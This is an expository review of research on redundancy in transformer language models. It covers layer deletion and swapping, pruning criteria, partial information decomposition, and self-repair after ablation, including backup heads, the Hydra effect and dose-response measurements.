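The last row is the most relevant to the robustness argument. If the middle layers were copies of each other, replacing them all with the central layer would have made no difference. Instead, it did much more damage than skipping them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a way of representing information but perform different functions on it. The shared representation explains why layer 20 can use layer 12's output and why a probe can detect the same concept at both layers, but it does not mean that layer 20 can replace layer 12.

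The result doesn't prove that the layers have no overlap at all, though, because running one layer twenty times also pushes the residual stream far outside the range that later layers were trained on.

Scores on GSM8K (school-level maths problems in words) and ARC (science exam questions) fell fastest under most of the treatments, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test everyday common sense, held up better. Sun and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning needs the layers to run in order, with one building on another's result. This also fits the benefit of repeating the side-by-side block, since its layers receive one another's output only from the second pass onward.

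### Replacing a layer and exchanging two

"Interchangeable" can mean two things, and Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, measured them separately. In a replacement test, layer j's weights overwrite layer i's, so that layer j runs twice and layer i not at all. In an interchange test, the two layers trade places and both still run once. Garcia scores each test by the average KL divergence from the intact model. A replacement can go either way round, so its distance is the larger of two values:

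d_repl(i, j) = max[KL(M‖M with j in place of i), KL(M‖M with i in place of j)]

Swapping two layers and replacing one with a copy of the other can give different results. Suppose layer 9 writes "the user is upset", layer 10 writes "the message is in French", and neither reads what the other writes. If the two are swapped, the residual stream is the same after both have run. If a copy of layer 9 replaces layer 10, the model writes "the user is upset" twice and loses "the message is in French". A harmless swap is therefore evidence that two layers work independently, but it doesn't show whether they do the same work.

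Garcia tested all 276 pairs of GPT-2-Medium's 24 layers on 100 short prompts, and the two tests largely agreed. When one layer replaced the other, the average divergence was below 0.1 for 98 of the pairs. The closest pairs were clustered in layers 4 to 8, counting from zero, and the lowest divergence was 0.036. Every pair with the first or last layer exceeded 2. So this small, older model has a group of middle layers that can replace each other fairly well, at least on average.

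Results varied more among larger models. In Qwen3-8B, the tests marked different layers as safe to remove, and removing those chosen by the interchange test did several times less damage than removing those chosen by the replacement test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of test made no difference to the damage, even though the interchange distances were lower throughout. Garcia also found that the gap between the tests grew during training in two Pythia models. These results come from one independent researcher and need replication, but they show that whether two layers are equivalent can depend on the test.

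Neither test establishes whether a particular concept is duplicated, because both compare whole layers and the duplicated content may be a small part of what each layer does. Replacing one layer with another can be harmless because both do the same thing or because both do very little. Replacement can also damage the model even when both layers independently write "upset", if each has other functions that are important to the model's output.

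### Choosing which layers to remove

Developers have a practical reason to care about dispensable layers. A model with fewer of them runs faster and costs less, and pruning is the deliberate removal of layers for that purpose. It requires some way to pick them, and a popular one is the cosine score,

score(i) = 1 − cos(x(i), x(i+1))

which measures how far a layer turns the stream away from its previous direction, averaged over many tokens. A layer with a low score changes the stream little, so it looks safe to delete.

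But a small change can be important. A layer that adds a vector at right angles to the stream and a tenth as long scores only about 0.005, yet later layers may act strongly on that vector. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that for any set of distinct texts with labels, and any score however small, they can construct a transformer that labels every text correctly but gets every one wrong without its lowest-scoring layer.

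A constructed model may not resemble a trained one, so the paper also reports tests on trained models. Layer 16 of OLMo has a low cosine score, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets and reduced it to chance on the harder ARC questions. Across the middle layers of three models, the correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy after removal was moderate in Pythia (−0.46), weak in Mistral (−0.23) and very weak in OLMo (−0.15). The correlations are negative because removing layers that turn the stream more tends to reduce accuracy more.

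They recommend measuring the loss itself. With r for the accuracy of guessing,

relevance(i) = 1 − (accuracy without layer i − r) / (accuracy of the full model − r)

with any negative difference counted as zero. A relevance of 1 means that the model falls to guessing without the layer, and 0 means no change. Measured like this, a layer's importance depends heavily on the task. Removing block 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a maths dataset and by about 1% on a coding one. Removing block 23 of Mistral improved maths by about 25% and made coding about 6% worse.

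At least part of the apparent fragility of reasoning under layer pruning comes from removing the wrong layers. Gromov and colleagues had earlier pruned Llama 2 70B, an 80-layer model, and found that accuracy on factual exam questions survived the first removals while accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell immediately. They inferred that reasoning needs the deeper layers more than factual recall does. Hinostroza and colleagues later pruned the smaller Llama 3 8B, using measured accuracy to choose which layers to remove. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers gone, and removing two blocks barely affected GSM8K accuracy.

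Which layers seem redundant also depends on what researchers are trying to preserve. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, removed seven or nine layers from each of three 8-billion-parameter models. They chose the layers using seven search methods and two standards, either low perplexity on web text or a clear margin in favour of the right answer on commonsense questions. Searches using the perplexity standard mostly removed a run of neighbouring layers past the middle, while those using the question standard removed more scattered ones. The two standards differed in both their texts and their scoring, and each setting had only one random seed, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

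Kim and colleagues also point out that damage doesn't add up. If Δ(S) is the increase in error after removing a set of layers S, then in general

Δ({i, j}) ≠ Δ({i}) + Δ({j})

because removing layer i changes what layer j reads. This matters for any search for duplicates. Two layers that hold copies of the same thing will each look dispensable on its own, and the model will fail only when both are gone. Joint damage far above the sum of the separate damages is therefore a sign of either duplication or self-repair, and a list of single deletions can't supply it. Hinostroza and colleagues did see individual layers become more or less important after others had gone.

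Many pruning studies also retrain the damaged model briefly, which makes the results harder to interpret because retraining can teach the remaining layers a function that none of them had before. If a behaviour returns after retraining, that is therefore no evidence that the model already held a second copy of it. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers, a short fine-tune removed most of the difference between careful and careless selection, and even choosing layers at random gave competitive results. When they removed half the layers, the model kept 42% of its full performance with careful selection and 21% with random selection.

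### Recognising an answer and working one out

How much of a model has survived if it can still pick the right answer from a list? Possibly very little, as one comparison in the data from Kim and colleagues suggests. With nine layers removed from Qwen3-8B by the same simple search, they obtained the following averages under the two standards:

| Qwen3-8B | Average perplexity on three text collections | Average accuracy on six question sets (%) |
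|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.6 | 74.1 |
| Nine layers removed, chosen to keep perplexity low | 32.4 | 54.7 |
| Nine layers removed, chosen to preserve right answers | 54,071 | 53.3 |

A perplexity of 54,071 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among about 54,000 tokens. It can't write a usable sentence, yet it scored almost the same as the model whose perplexity had only doubled. Both scored well above the roughly 38% expected from guessing on these question sets. A model can answer these questions by comparing a few fixed options, so scoring above chance shows that some of the knowledge remains, but not that the model can still use it in an ordinary reply.

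Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, measured that difference after retraining. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each on answers generated by its unpruned version. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required generating an answer, such as maths, code and summaries.

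They then retrained all the pruned models' weights on GSM8K's own training problems, to give them the best chance of recovering. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. A model from outside the study, which had lost half its depth and then trained on about 94 billion tokens, solved only 23.9% of the problems. That model differed from the others in too many ways for a strict comparison, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

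They had chosen the layers by the cosine score or taken them from the end of the stack. Given what Hinostroza and colleagues found about that score, a better choice might have narrowed the gap. This objection doesn't apply to their other experiment, in which they removed every layer one at a time (except the first, in most cases) and retrained nothing. Removing some layers had almost no effect. Removing others sharply reduced performance in maths and coding but mostly left summaries of news articles as good as before. The depth of these layers differed between models.

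Part of the explanation could be that disagreements accumulate. If an altered model agrees with the original on 95% of tokens, and the disagreements are independent, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is about 0.6%. Many disagreements are harmless changes of wording, but a solution has many places where one could introduce an error.

Accumulation isn't the whole explanation. Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama still caused large losses, so the damage affected the ability to calculate. In Qwen, removing layer 23 caused a sharp rise in unbalanced parentheses in code. The text often stayed coherent even when removing a layer made maths and coding collapse. By contrast, Mistral without layer 24 solved problems as well as before but went on rambling after it had given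 a valid answer.

That last case is one of the few in this literature that resembles an interaction pattern. Studies usually measure performance on next-token prediction, multiple-choice questions, maths and code, and Kim and colleagues warn that instruction-following may show a different pattern of redundancy. Removing a layer may change a model's tone or how readily it refuses without lowering its benchmark scores.

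### The same critical layers after further training

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) examined whether later training spreads a skill across more layers if it first depends on one. They compared four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One was the base model, trained only to predict text. The other three had also gone through post-training, which turns a base model into a usable product. One of these was trained to follow instructions, one on the written reasoning of a stronger model, and one by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions.

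The researchers zeroed every layer of every version, one at a time, and tested the result on GSM8K and a set of 500 competition problems. Drops in accuracy reached 60–80% at the critical layers, which were layer 23 in Qwen and mainly layers 15 and 18 in Llama. The same layers were critical in all four versions, for both easy and hard problems. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote fluently but got the maths wrong. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, neither family had a critical layer, and the largest drops were 10–30%.

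To see what might be special about the critical layers, Nepal and colleagues clustered the token vectors of a long maths prompt at each depth and compared the clusters with those after the first layer. The clusters changed most sharply in layers 20 to 25 of Qwen and 13 to 18 of Llama, which include the critical layers. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, since it used only one prompt for each task, and a change in the clusters could accompany the maths without causing it.

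The stability is limited evidence about model updates. It shows that the models kept depending on the same layer after post-training, even though the training changed how well they reasoned. All four versions in a family also began from the same pre-trained weights. Qwen and Llama began from different weights and have different critical layers, so a developer who replaces one base model with another has no reason to expect the critical layer to stay in the same place. The dependence that persisted was also a single point of failure, which is the opposite of the redundancy that the robustness argument needs.

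### Copied bits and combined bits

So far, redundancy has meant that the model can lose a part without much harm. Information theory defines redundancy by the information the parts provide, and calls its opposite synergy. Two examples with coin flips show the difference.

Let Y be a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and let two sources, X₁ and X₂, be exact copies of it. Their information about Y is redundant because either source alone gives the full 1 bit.

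Let X₁ and X₂ be two independent fair coin flips, and let Y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Either flip alone leaves Y at fifty-fifty, but together they determine it, so their information about Y is synergistic. Sarcasm can work a little like this. "Well done" is sincere after a success and sarcastic after a failure, so one needs both the words and the event to tell which is meant.

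| | Information from X₁ alone | From X₂ alone | From both | Left if one source is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

Partial information decomposition, a method that Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, generalises this. It divides what two sources jointly reveal about Y into four amounts:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

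Each source alone supplies its unique part plus the redundant part. These equations don't fix all four amounts, so one needs another rule to define the redundant part. Williams and Beer's rule takes the smaller of the two sources' information about each value of Y and averages over the values. For the copied bits, it gives 1 redundant bit and nothing else, and for XOR, 1 synergistic bit and nothing else.

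The last column of the table assumes that losing one source doesn't change the other. If X₂ equals Y only because it is computed from X₁, the decomposition still gives 1 redundant bit. Like a probe, it can't distinguish duplicated content from carried content.

### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied these ideas to the parts of working models. They gave models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to comforting someone after a loss, and had them write 100 tokens in reply. At every token they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector, which gave a series of 100 numbers for each head on each prompt. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they measured experts instead of attention heads. It is a mixture-of-experts model,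 which has many small networks called experts and uses only some of them for each token.

For every pair of heads, they then calculated how much information the two heads' values at one token give about their values at the next, and decomposed that information with an extension of the method above. They measured synergy as the information available only from the two heads together at both tokens, and redundancy as the information available from each head separately at both tokens. They averaged each measure over all the pairs a head belongs to, ranked the heads on both, and subtracted one rank from the other.

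Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call these groups the synergistic core and the redundant periphery, after a similar pattern that Luppi and others reported in the human brain. Pythia-1B lacked the pattern at the start of training and developed it gradually, so the transformer design alone doesn't produce it.

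The ranking of heads from most synergistic to most redundant predicted damage in two tests. In the first, switching off heads in order from the most synergistic changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order. In the second, noise was added to the weights of a quarter of the heads before measuring accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Noise in the most synergistic quarter did the most harm, noise in the most redundant quarter did the least, and noise in a random quarter fell in between.

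They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only the more synergistic half of its heads, the more redundant half, or a random half. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions gave no significant difference between the three. With reinforcement learning, the synergistic half beat the random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and the redundant half by about 5, on average over five runs of each kind. They attribute the contrast to supervised training encouraging memorisation and reinforcement learning encouraging general skill, but results from one small model on one subject can't establish that explanation.

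### Fragile and robust middle layers

Lad and colleagues found that the middle layers are the safest to delete, while Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the most damaging heads to disturb are mostly in the middle. Both results can be right because the experiments were very different.

The layer-deletion and head-noise experiments differ in how much of the model they disrupt and in which parts. Deleting one layer of 32 removes about 3% of the stack, while the MATH test added noise to up to a quarter of all the heads at once. Deleting a layer also removes its MLP along with its attention, and the first layer's special role is a property of the whole layer. The head experiments left the MLPs in place, so they could miss much of what makes the layers at either end of the stack indispensable.

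Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues focus mainly on the task, suggesting that the redundancy in earlier pruning studies may be an artefact of tests that don't require a model to combine information. The work on GSM8K supports their main point, since deleting layers showed that some in the middle and later parts of the stack are critical for maths. But it doesn't particularly support synergy as the cause. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared synergistic heads with random heads without matching them for depth, and synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers. The extra damage might therefore come from the heads' position rather than their synergy. Comparing more and less synergistic heads within the same layer would separate the two effects.

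The measure also limits what the study can show about copies of meaning. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using a vector's length is a simplification because it discards the direction, which identifies a concept under the linear representation hypothesis. Two heads can count as redundant because their output lengths rise and fall together, even if one encodes grammar and the other tone. Two heads that both encode "the user is upset" can still count as synergistic if the rest of their output makes the lengths vary in unrelated ways.

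## How later layers respond when a component is removed

To find out why a model can still give the right answer after losing a layer, researchers remove one component and compare each later component's output with and without it. They often remove only part of a layer, such as its attention sublayer, one attention head, or a single MLP neuron.

When a component is removed, later components respond in ways that can hide much of the damage. But some apparent backups are components that were already counteracting the removed one and now have less to counteract. These two explanations have different implications for the robustness argument.

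### Direct and total effects

A head can help the model predict a word in two ways. It can write a vector that raises the word's score when the output table reads the final stream, or it can write something that later layers use. The score is called a logit, and it is the number the model gives each token before converting the scores into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, each component has its own share of the logit. If w is the column of the output table for the correct token, C is the vector that the head adds, and S is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream, then

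direct effect = (w · C) / S

Researchers measure an attention head's total effect on a logit by replacing the head's output, letting every later component recompute its output, and recording how much the logit changes. The indirect effect is the part of that change that comes through the later components.

If nothing after the head reacted, removing it would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect (ΔDE). Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the departure from this:

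self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss. If the logit had fallen by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2. They would call this breakage rather than repair, since later components must have lowered the logit further.

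This measure works best for later layers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Early layers mostly supply input for other layers. Later layers also use representations such as "the user is upset" as input, so a measure based on direct effects could miss most of the repair of such a representation.

### Three replacements for a missing output

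An ablation replaces a component's output with something else. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 when a statement is true and 3 when it is false. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, which is lower than the neuron's output for either true or false statements. Mean ablation sets it to 4, the average over equal numbers of true and false statements, which removes the difference between them but keeps the neuron's usual level. Resample ablation uses the neuron's output on another input, which might be 3, 5, or some other value if the input is unrelated text. Researchers usually repeat this with many inputs and average the results.

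All three ablation methods can put the model into a state that no real text would produce. Zero ablation is usually the most drastic, because many components' outputs are never near zero in normal operation.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and others found the best-known early case in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, others that had contributed little, which they called backup name movers, began to do the same job.

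Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 2.57 in the intact model. Removing all three name movers reduces this margin only to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

Wang and others suspected that dropout was responsible. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network, which could teach the rest to cope without them. McGrath and colleagues tested this explanation on a version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, which had trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that end just before a fact, such as the sport a baseball player is known for. For each prompt they

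1. ran the intact model and calculated the direct effect of every attention and MLP part on its top prediction,
2. replaced the output of one part, at the last token, with that part's output on 15 other prompts in turn,
3. calculated all the later direct effects again and added up the changes.

When McGrath and colleagues removed the attention part of layer 18 on one prompt, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention parts barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Several late MLPs that had been lowering the logit of the top prediction also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. On average, repair was incomplete for every attention layer after layer 13.

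The result rules out dropout as a necessary cause, but it doesn't explain why a model would learn to handle damage that doesn't occur in use. McGrath and colleagues suggest, as a conjecture, that training may occasionally break parts of the network by accident, which would favour networks that tolerate such damage.

The two responses also varied with depth. Other attention components accounted for much more of the response when an early layer's attention was removed than when a later layer's was. By layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs opposing the prediction less. The name "Hydra", after the monster that regrows its heads, fits only the attention response, because the late MLPs don't replace the attention that was removed.

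### Repair on ordinary text

Tests using names and facts are narrow, but Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads while models processed ordinary text, including a million tokens of the Pile, a large dataset used to train EleutherAI's Pythia models. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Across several model families and sizes, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, meaning that components after the removed head made up for at least some of its lost effect.

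The model usually repaired only part of the loss, and the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it recovered almost nothing, and sometimes it overcompensated, giving the correct token a higher score than before the helpful head was removed. A single figure, such as "late heads are 70% repaired", would therefore be wrong for most individual predictions.

Part of the repair doesn't come from any layer. Before the output table reads the stream, the final normalisation divides it by S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller number S′ and everything else in the stream counts for more. For a head with only the final normalisation after it, the change is

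Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so self-repair is 0.29. This offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, even though no other component's output changed.

For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, S fell in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat the figure as a rough guide because such ratios are very unstable and they had to clip each one to the range 0 to 100%.

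They traced another part to individual MLP neurons. In the last MLP of Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had usually been lowering the correct token's score, and it lowered the score less once the head was gone. A few such neurons could account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, where an MLP has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron made up at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that contributed most varied from token to token. For the Pythia head, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out.

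Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation or follow simple rules. Some of the self-repair they found is a side effect of how the model scales its output, and some comes from neurons that were already active before the component was removed.

### Spare copies and counterforces

McGrath and colleagues use two toy circuits to explain how different mechanisms can give the same result in a removal experiment. In both, an earlier component writes x, a later one writes f, and the output x + f doesn't change when x is removed. In the first circuit, f always equals −x, so the output is 0 with or without x. In the second, f is 0 while x is present and supplies the missing amount when x is removed, so the output stays at its original value.

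In practice, cancellation is usually partial. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3x, so self-repair is 0.7x, or 70%. But the two components together added only 0.3x, and all of that is lost. A self-repair score can therefore be high even when the removed component's net effect is completely lost.

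The two mechanisms respond differently to other changes, as in this example with invented numbers. Two circuits each supply 4 units of some concept when intact. In the first, the later layer is a spare copy that writes 4 units whenever the earlier layer writes fewer than 2. In the second, the later layer is a counterforce that always writes minus half of what the earlier layer wrote.

| Case (invented numbers) | Spare copy | Counterforce |
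|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 + 0 = 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Earlier layer 10% weaker | 3.6 + 0 = 3.6 | 7.2 − 3.6 = 3.6 |
| Earlier layer removed | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Earlier layer's output reversed | −4 + 4 = 0 | −8 + 4 = −4 |
| Later layer removed | 4 | 8 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

After a small change, the totals are the same for the counterforce and the spare copy, but the amount of compensation differs. The counterforce has offset half of the earlier layer's loss of 0.8, while the spare copy has offset nothing because it hasn't switched on. A counterforce offsets the same share of a loss of any size, whereas this kind of spare copy offsets none of a small loss and all of a large one. A spare copy could instead be graded, filling in whatever is missing, and would then hide small changes as well.

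Large changes to an earlier layer's output show more clearly whether a later layer holds a spare copy of a concept or counteracts the earlier layer. When the earlier layer is removed, the concept survives if the later layer holds a spare copy, but disappears if the later layer was counteracting it. If the later layer counteracts the earlier one, reversing the earlier layer's output also reverses their combined output.

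Removing both layers eliminates the concept in either circuit, and the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses. Removing either layer alone has no effect in the spare-copy circuit. In the counterforce circuit, removing the earlier layer weakens the concept by 4 units and removing the later one strengthens it by 4. A joint loss larger than the sum is therefore not proof of a spare copy. Removing the later layer after the earlier one is more informative, because this weakens the concept by 4 units if the later layer was a spare copy and has no effect if it was a counterforce.

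Only a later layer that acts as a spare copy of the earlier one supports the robustness argument. A later layer that counteracts the earlier one makes the behaviour less sensitive to changes in the earlier layer's strength, but adds a new way for it to fail. If an edit damages only the later layer, the concept's strength doubles from 4 units to 8, and a model that had been gently sympathetic might become effusive.

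### Measuring the response dose by dose

Most self-repair experiments compare a component at full strength with the same component removed, so they can't show whether later layers respond abruptly or gradually. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the component's strength in steps instead. They had versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether short factual statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact.

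Ahmad and colleagues first located the neurons that mattered most to the verdict, which they call the core: one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. When they gave the core neurons the values they would have had on the partner statement, the margin between the right and wrong answers fell by 53–57%. They describe this as the core carrying more than half of the effect. But the swap inserts the wrong signal as well as removing the right one, so if the core fully controlled the verdict, the margin would reverse, a fall of 200%. The core neurons are therefore very influential, but much of the verdict comes from elsewhere.

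The experiment then set the core to various doses. If a is a core neuron's value on the statement and a′ its value on the partner, then m = (a + a′)/2 is the midpoint, Δ = a′ − a is the contrast, and the dose λ sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it is midway between that value and the partner's, and gives no sign of whether the statement is true. At λ = −1 it has the partner's value and gives the opposite signal.

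At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component was helping the verdict. They gave that component the value it would have had on the partner statement, with the partner's core set to the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive result, E, means that the component supports the right answer, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the results lay close to a straight line,

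E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that remains when the core gives no signal and γ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if γ is negative, because its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. If γ is positive, they call it a relay.

The candidates were chosen from the weights alone, by looking for neurons and attention outputs that raise or lower the scores of words related to truth. Of the 81 candidates that came after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The original, untuned models showed the same kind of response.

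E rose roughly in proportion to the dose, rather than staying flat until a threshold as it would with a switch. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to the results at three doses, and it explained 65–91% of the variation at two doses in between, depending on the model. The line is an approximation, since a slightly curved fit predicted the in-between doses better. It also fails beyond λ = −1, where most components stop responding in proportion. Later layers can therefore offset a steady share of a moderate change but a smaller share of an extreme one.

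Ahmad and colleagues conclude that components usually compensate by reducing opposition that was already present. Their fitted lines partly support this, because they show that most of these components respond gradually. But a negative slope alone doesn't show that a component opposes the right answer in the intact model. Two of their counterweights in Mistral illustrate the difference between having a negative slope and opposing the right answer. The values come from the fitted lines, averaged over true and false statements.

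| Contribution to the right answer | Core intact (λ = 1) | Core gives no signal (λ = 0) | Core reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 8773 in layer 31 | −0.79 | −0.39 | about 0 |
| Neuron 4907 in layer 24 | about 0 | +0.10 | +0.19 |

Neuron 8773 behaves like the counterforce in the toy circuit. It opposes the right answer from the start, and does so half as strongly once the core's signal is gone. Neuron 4907 contributes almost nothing at first, then supports the right answer when the core stops doing so. Since the core gives no signal at λ = 0, this support must come from other evidence, which makes the neuron a small, graded spare copy. Both neurons have negative slopes and would look like self-repair in an ordinary ablation, but the sign of "own" distinguishes them.

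The dose scale may also explain some of the noise in earlier studies. Any replacement value v corresponds to a dose,

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

For the neuron that outputs 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, m is 4 and Δ is −2 on a true statement. Mean ablation (v = 4) gives a dose of 0, which removes the signal. Resampling gives −1 if the other input is a false statement and 1 if it is a true one, so it either reverses the signal or leaves it unchanged. Zero ablation gives −4, far beyond anything the neuron would produce on a real statement, so it inserts a strong signal in the opposite direction instead of removing the original. Mean ablation can also fail when a pair's contrast is small, and in their data it reached doses as large as 5.1.

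Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-mover task in GPT-2 Small, applying a range of doses to two name movers in layer 9. Of the ten later heads in the published circuit, seven responded linearly to the dose, all with negative slopes. The strongest response (γ = −0.89) came from a head that earlier work had identified as suppressing whatever the model is about to predict. The next strongest, from a backup name mover, had a slope of −0.13. On this measure, most of the reaction to losing name movers came from reduced suppression.

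Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the components they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas deletion does. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly one task, at one answer position, and that their results don't rule out components that switch on only after damage.

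### Corrections between neighbouring layers

Components that counteract an earlier component often sit many layers after it. Patrawala and colleagues found a similar response between adjacent layers, with each layer partly cancelling the one before. Of the seven model families they examined, only GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack this pattern.

Training seems to produce the opposition between neighbouring components. In OLMo 7B, consistent opposition was absent 5% of the way through training, appeared at about 21%, and then strengthened and spread to more layers. The MLPs do most of the cancelling, since they tend to oppose both the attention component just before them and the MLP of the previous layer.

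Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer was reacting to the other by varying how much of layer i's contribution layer i+1 received, from none to double the normal amount. Layer i+1's opposition to the contribution grew almost in proportion. When they deleted the contribution, layer i+1 often began to write in the same direction as the missing vector, mainly in the early layers.

That reversal would be surprising if the next layer only opposed earlier output, because removing what it opposes should reduce its own output in that direction to zero, not change its sign. One possible explanation is that layer i+1 provides some independent support for the same content, like a component with a positive "own" value, and that its normal correction hides this. The boost could then be a modest form of duplication. However, Patrawala and colleagues warn that deleting a whole contribution puts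 the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the boost may be unrelated to the correction mechanism.

They also estimated how layer i+1 would respond to small changes along the strongest directions in layer i's output. The responses clustered around two values. For every unit that layer i added, layer i+1 subtracted about one unit along some directions and added about another half unit along others. They suggest, but haven't directly tested, that a layer adds several possible readings of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones after attending to more of the context. In the number 1,808,202, for example, a layer might add readings in which the final "202" belongs to hundreds, thousands or millions.

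If the next layer cancels nearly all of a layer's output along some directions, deleting that layer loses little along those directions, because the next layer would have removed that content anyway. This may help explain why transformers tolerate the deletion of a middle layer, without assuming a lasting second copy of the content. It can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 tolerates such deletions without showing this cancellation. GPT-2 Small also has the best-documented backup heads, so backups don't require cancellation between neighbouring layers either.

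### Finding backups by removing two things

A dormant backup is hard to find in an intact model. If it contributes nothing while the main component works, deleting it changes nothing, so it looks the same as a component with no role. Gong and colleagues prove that in some cases no score based on a component's activation, its local influence on the output and the effect of deleting it alone can distinguish the two.

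Their method, conditional co-ablation, deletes each candidate twice, once with the main components in place and once after removing them. Its score is the growth in the candidate's effect:

growth = size of effect with main components removed − size of effect with them present

The size is the squared change in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. A spare copy should have positive growth because it matters more once the main components are gone. A pure counterforce should have negative growth because its effect is large while there is something to oppose and small afterwards. The method makes the same comparison that separated the two toy circuits.

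In GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads by growth. The ranking separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, at similar depths and with similar damage to the model, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the response depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. With the name movers removed, keeping the normalisation fixed raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, which shows that rescaling doesn't create the backup signal.

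Removing the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model eliminated roughly 0.85 of the margin between the right and wrong names. When the backups could respond, the loss was only 0.28, so their response prevented a further loss of 0.57. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined.

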